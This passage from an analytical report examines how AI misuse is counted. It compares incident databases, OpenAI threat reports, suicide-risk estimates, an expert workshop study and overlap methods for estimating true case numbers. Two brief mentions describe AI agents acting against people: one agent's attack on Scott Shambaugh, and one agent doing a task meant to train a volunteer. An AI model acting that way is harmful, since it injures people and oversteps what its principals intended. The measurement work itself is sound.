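Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives more recent figures from two databases. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Its human editors check whether AI was sufficiently involved in each submitted case. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software that collects news in many languages, and its count reached a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026. According to Stanford HAI, the human editors produce better records than the software but work more slowly and favour English-language media and prominent cases.

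Both databases also cover accidents and other matters that are not misuse. The AI Incident Database, for example, includes robotaxi crashes and wrongful arrests based on facial recognition. In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) classed 81 of 133 incidents (61%) from May to November 2025 as misuse. This figure is weak evidence because elsewhere in the paper Huwyler names unreliable outputs and bias as the most common problems.

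Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, publishes a summary of new entries every three months and sorts them into groups. The table combines the smaller groups.

| Group | February to April 2026 | May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 16 | 25 |
| Sexual images and sexual abuse | 11 | 12 |
| Errors in court papers, journalism and official documents | 10 | 19 |
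| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dependence | 9 | 11 |
| All other groups | 41 | 54 |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

Fraud and politics are near the top here, as they were in Google's study. The increase of 39 entries between the two periods is much harder to interpret. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns that the groups do not measure how often harm occurred, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, he noticed manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo and then searched back through the local press, which added a cluster of incidents from one small country. He had searched Balkan news sources in a similar way that spring, and some of the scams he added dated from 2023 and 2024.

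The editors also add important cases late. The shooting at Florida State University and the school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, happened in spring 2025, and the database dates Brett Dadig's stalking to May 2025, but the editors added all three cases between May and July 2026. They are therefore probably missing from the 362 incidents that Stanford HAI reported for 2025.

The number of new entries has kept growing. According to Atherton's summaries, the editors added 101 from August to October 2025 and 108 over the following three months. By mid-November 2026 the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1828, 210 more than at the end of July. Some of this growth must come from harder work by the editors, but nobody has published a figure that separates that from a rise in incidents.

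Atherton has no separate group for wasted effort, so anyone who wanted to count such cases would have to read every entry. In April 2026, a reportedly AI-generated picture misled authorities searching for an escaped wolf in Daejeon, South Korea. Atherton listed that case with misuse of people's likenesses. He put AkiraBot, a program that used OpenAI's models to send spam through website contact forms, under cybersecurity. Invented court citations are in a third group, and an AI agent that completed a task meant to teach a new volunteer is in a fourth.

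The chatbot group has the opposite problem, because it combines people who allegedly planned attacks with people whom a chatbot allegedly harmed. MIT researchers are trying to sort the entries more consistently by having language models classify them. In a pilot, they compared eight models with two expert reviewers, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Better sorting would make the database easier to use, but the database would still lack unreported cases.

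### What press attention does to the numbers

Booth (2026), a reporter at *Time*, wrote that reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Misuse very probably increased in those years, since far more people were using AI. But a count of news reports can rise just as fast without any change in misuse. If 10,000 incidents happened every year and the share that reached the database rose from 2.33% to 3.62%, the count would rise from 233 to 362, as it did from 2024 to 2025.

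According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. News about AI companies' investments and new models has grown enormously, so the share can fall even while the number of incidents rises, and the decline does not show that AI has become safer. Because the amount of AI news has changed so much, a simple count of articles is also a poor guide to the trend in incidents.

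The OECD's total of about 19,565 in early December 2026 is also much broader than it looks, because it includes "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. Of 17 consecutive entries from the first two days of December, nine were hazards, and seven of those were mainly warnings or forecasts. One was about Elon Musk warning of human extinction, and another was about the Greek prime minister telling students about deepfakes. The monthly peak of 435 excludes hazards, because Stanford HAI took it from a search limited to incidents.

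Old events can also appear as new ones. The OECD has an entry dated 1 December 2026 for a lawsuit by New Mexico over Grok's images of children, and one dated the next day for a settlement over books that Anthropic had used years earlier. A scandal with many lawsuits can therefore raise the count long after the original harm.

Even the totals are unstable. The OECD's total was about 17,629 in mid-September 2026, but a version of the page with entries from two days later showed about 17,048, possibly because the software had merged or removed entries. The drop of almost 600 is larger than the highest monthly count of incidents, so small changes in the total mean little.

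### Threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies can see misuse that the press never reports, because they have records of the conversations. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on accounts it has banned. The clearest recent example of harassment in these reports is a Chinese campaign against critics of the government.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a banned account that the company linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

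Those reports described a much larger effort to silence critics in China and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The methods included filing mass complaints to get dissidents' social media accounts removed, forging documents, and posing as US officials in messages meant to intimidate critics. CyberScoop called it a worldwide campaign of harassment and silencing.

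OpenAI found online activity that matched some of these methods, which makes the account more credible. The case is strong evidence that a state-linked group harassed people and used AI. The size of the campaign is less certain, because it comes from an official's reports on his own organisation's work, and officials have reason to make such work look impressive. ChatGPT's known contribution was small. It edited paperwork about harassment, while the operators used other models, especially Chinese ones that they ran themselves, so the case is weak evidence that ChatGPT made the harassment worse.

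Another case in the same report involved accounts that OpenAI thinks were probably based in China. The users asked for information about Americans and guidance on face-swapping software, and drafted emails to state officials and policy analysts. OpenAI compares the emails to attempts at social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving away information or access.

The reports also offer some evidence about uplift. In one Russia-linked influence operation, some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concluded that how popular the posting accounts were probably mattered more than the use of AI. The same may be true of harassment campaigns, since a nasty post does more damage when more people see it.

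OpenAI can follow only part of an operation. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described ten cases and called the company only one part of a larger system. By October 2025, OpenAI was increasingly finding groups that used several companies' models. The accounts described in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) used ChatGPT to write posts for invented Americans and Chinese immigrants, and asked it for code to automate logging in to several social networks. OpenAI could read that request, but it would need the social networks' help to learn how often the users ran the code.

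The choice of cases is a bigger limitation for studying harassment. Of the seven detailed case studies in the February 2026 report, two concern scams, four concern covert influence, and one concerns the emails to American officials and analysts. None concerns a lone man stalking a former partner. Anthropic's August 2025 report on extortion with Claude Code concerned an attack on organisations. Companies have good reasons to publish such cases, because other companies can use the details to find the same criminals. Publishing a stalker's conversations would not help anyone else find him and could expose his victim.

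Companies also ban people without announcing it. For example, the public learned of Jesse Van Rootselaar's ban only after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A published list of selected cases can't show how many similar bans there have been.

### How often people ask for harmful information

There is little good public data on the dangerous questions people ask chatbots. In their tests, Tech Against Terrorism and GAO measured how often chatbots answered such questions, but they wrote the questions themselves, so the results don't show how often real users ask them.

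A company could easily count refused requests, but the total would be hard to interpret. Van Rootselaar, who had more than 1,800 refusals by OpenAI's account, would add as much to it as 1,800 people who each asked one bad question out of curiosity. Counting users would avoid this but would treat a novelist's single question the same as Van Rootselaar's months of prompts. The most useful figure would be the number of users who return to the same dangerous subject after several refusals, though it would still include some researchers and writers.

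OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. Some of them would have been counted in more than one week, so multiplying by 52 would greatly overstate the yearly total.

The estimate is sensitive to small errors because such conversations are rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the other users, those errors would account for about 400,000 people, a third of the total. The method would also miss people who hide their intentions. The real number could be well above or below 1.2 million, but it is certainly large.

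These conversations should not be counted as misuse. People who tell a chatbot that they want to die are usually disclosing distress, and many want help or someone to listen. If a suicidal person asks for dangerous details, the chatbot should withhold them and encourage the person to contact someone who can help, but the request still has little in common with a plan to attack other people.

A ban may be reasonable for a user who is planning to hurt someone, but banning a suicidal user also removes any encouragement from the chatbot to seek help. A single figure for "harmful conversations" would combine these groups, and the people in distress would probably far outnumber the attackers. Some people belong to both groups, as the conversations before the Florida State University shooting suggest, so companies still have to check conversations about suicide for threats to others.

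### What 43 experts saw in their own work

People who work in "trust and safety", the field concerned with protecting people from harm online, deal with abuse every day and know of cases that never reach a database. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) brought together 43 of these workers from 15 countries. The researchers held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025, one each on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism.

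Experts in every group said that generative AI had made abuse faster and cheaper and opened it to less skilled people. One expert on harassment said that making a fake image used to take Photoshop, expertise and time. Another said the targets had widened from celebrities to high school teachers and students. Kelley and colleagues' child-safety group was the most alarmed. One member said that reports and other work sometimes grew by a couple of hundred percent in a year, while resources stayed about the same.

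That workload is useful evidence because it comes from people's reports to those organisations, many of which journalists would not have covered. In one case that might never appear in a court record or a newspaper, a participant helped a man who was being blackmailed with an AI-generated sexual image. The image was legal in the country that hosted it, so the participant could get it removed only because it broke the platform's rules.

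The experts expected different effects. Those who worked on elections thought AI might change little, because the internet already held more falsehoods than anyone could moderate. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument about propaganda in 2023. The harassment experts said their defences had failed before generative AI added to the load.

Kelley and colleagues did not set out to measure how common misuse is. Only one group of eight to ten people discussed each subject, and group discussion can lead members towards the same view. The workshops took place in Google's offices, and most of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI models and runs large platforms. The last workshop ended almost a year before the flood of Grok images, so the experts' comments about sexual images that are cheap to make describe an earlier stage of the problem.

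### Five events counted in three ways

The differences between sources are easiest to see when they cover the same events, so the table counts five cases in three ways. The media column counts distinct incidents, as a database would. The court column counts known prosecutions and lawsuits. The developer column counts accounts that an AI company has publicly linked to the event.

| Event | Media | Courts | Developers |
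|---|---|---|---|
| Brett Dadig's stalking | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | 1 | 38 | 2 |
| Attack on Scott Shambaugh by an AI agent | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake picture of the Lancaster bridge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese campaign against critics | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 39 | 3 |

The attack on Shambaugh counts twice in the media column because the AI Incident Database has a separate entry for the invented quotations in Ars Technica's story about it. Tumbler Ridge dominates the court column because British Columbia sued, as did 37 victims, relatives and witnesses, or groups of them. The killer died, so there was no prosecution. The Chinese campaign counts as one account in the developer column, although the user described thousands of fake social media accounts.

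The choice of source affects which kinds of misuse appear common, as well as the total count. Dadig's stalking, the attack on Shambaugh and the Chinese campaign all involved harassment. They make up two-thirds of the media count and a third of the developer count, but only one of the 39 court cases. A researcher who used only court records would conclude that harassment with AI was very rare compared with violence.

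Sources can also place the same case in different years. OpenAI flagged Van Rootselaar's account in 2025, but the press and the courts dealt with the case in 2026. A developer's annual report could therefore show a fall in violent cases in a year when press reports and court records showed a rise.

Adding the three columns would give 48 but count Tumbler Ridge 41 times. A better method is to match records of the same event and see how much the lists overlap. Biologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking some animals and counting how many reappear in a second catch.

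Suppose reporters find 40 stalking cases that involved a chatbot, court records contain 20, and ten cases are on both lists. The reporters found half of the court cases, and if they also found half of all the others, there would be 80 cases. But reporters often learn about a case from court papers, so they probably find a much smaller share of the cases that never reach a court. If that share is one in ten, the 30 cases that only reporters found would represent 300, and the total with the 20 court cases would be 320.
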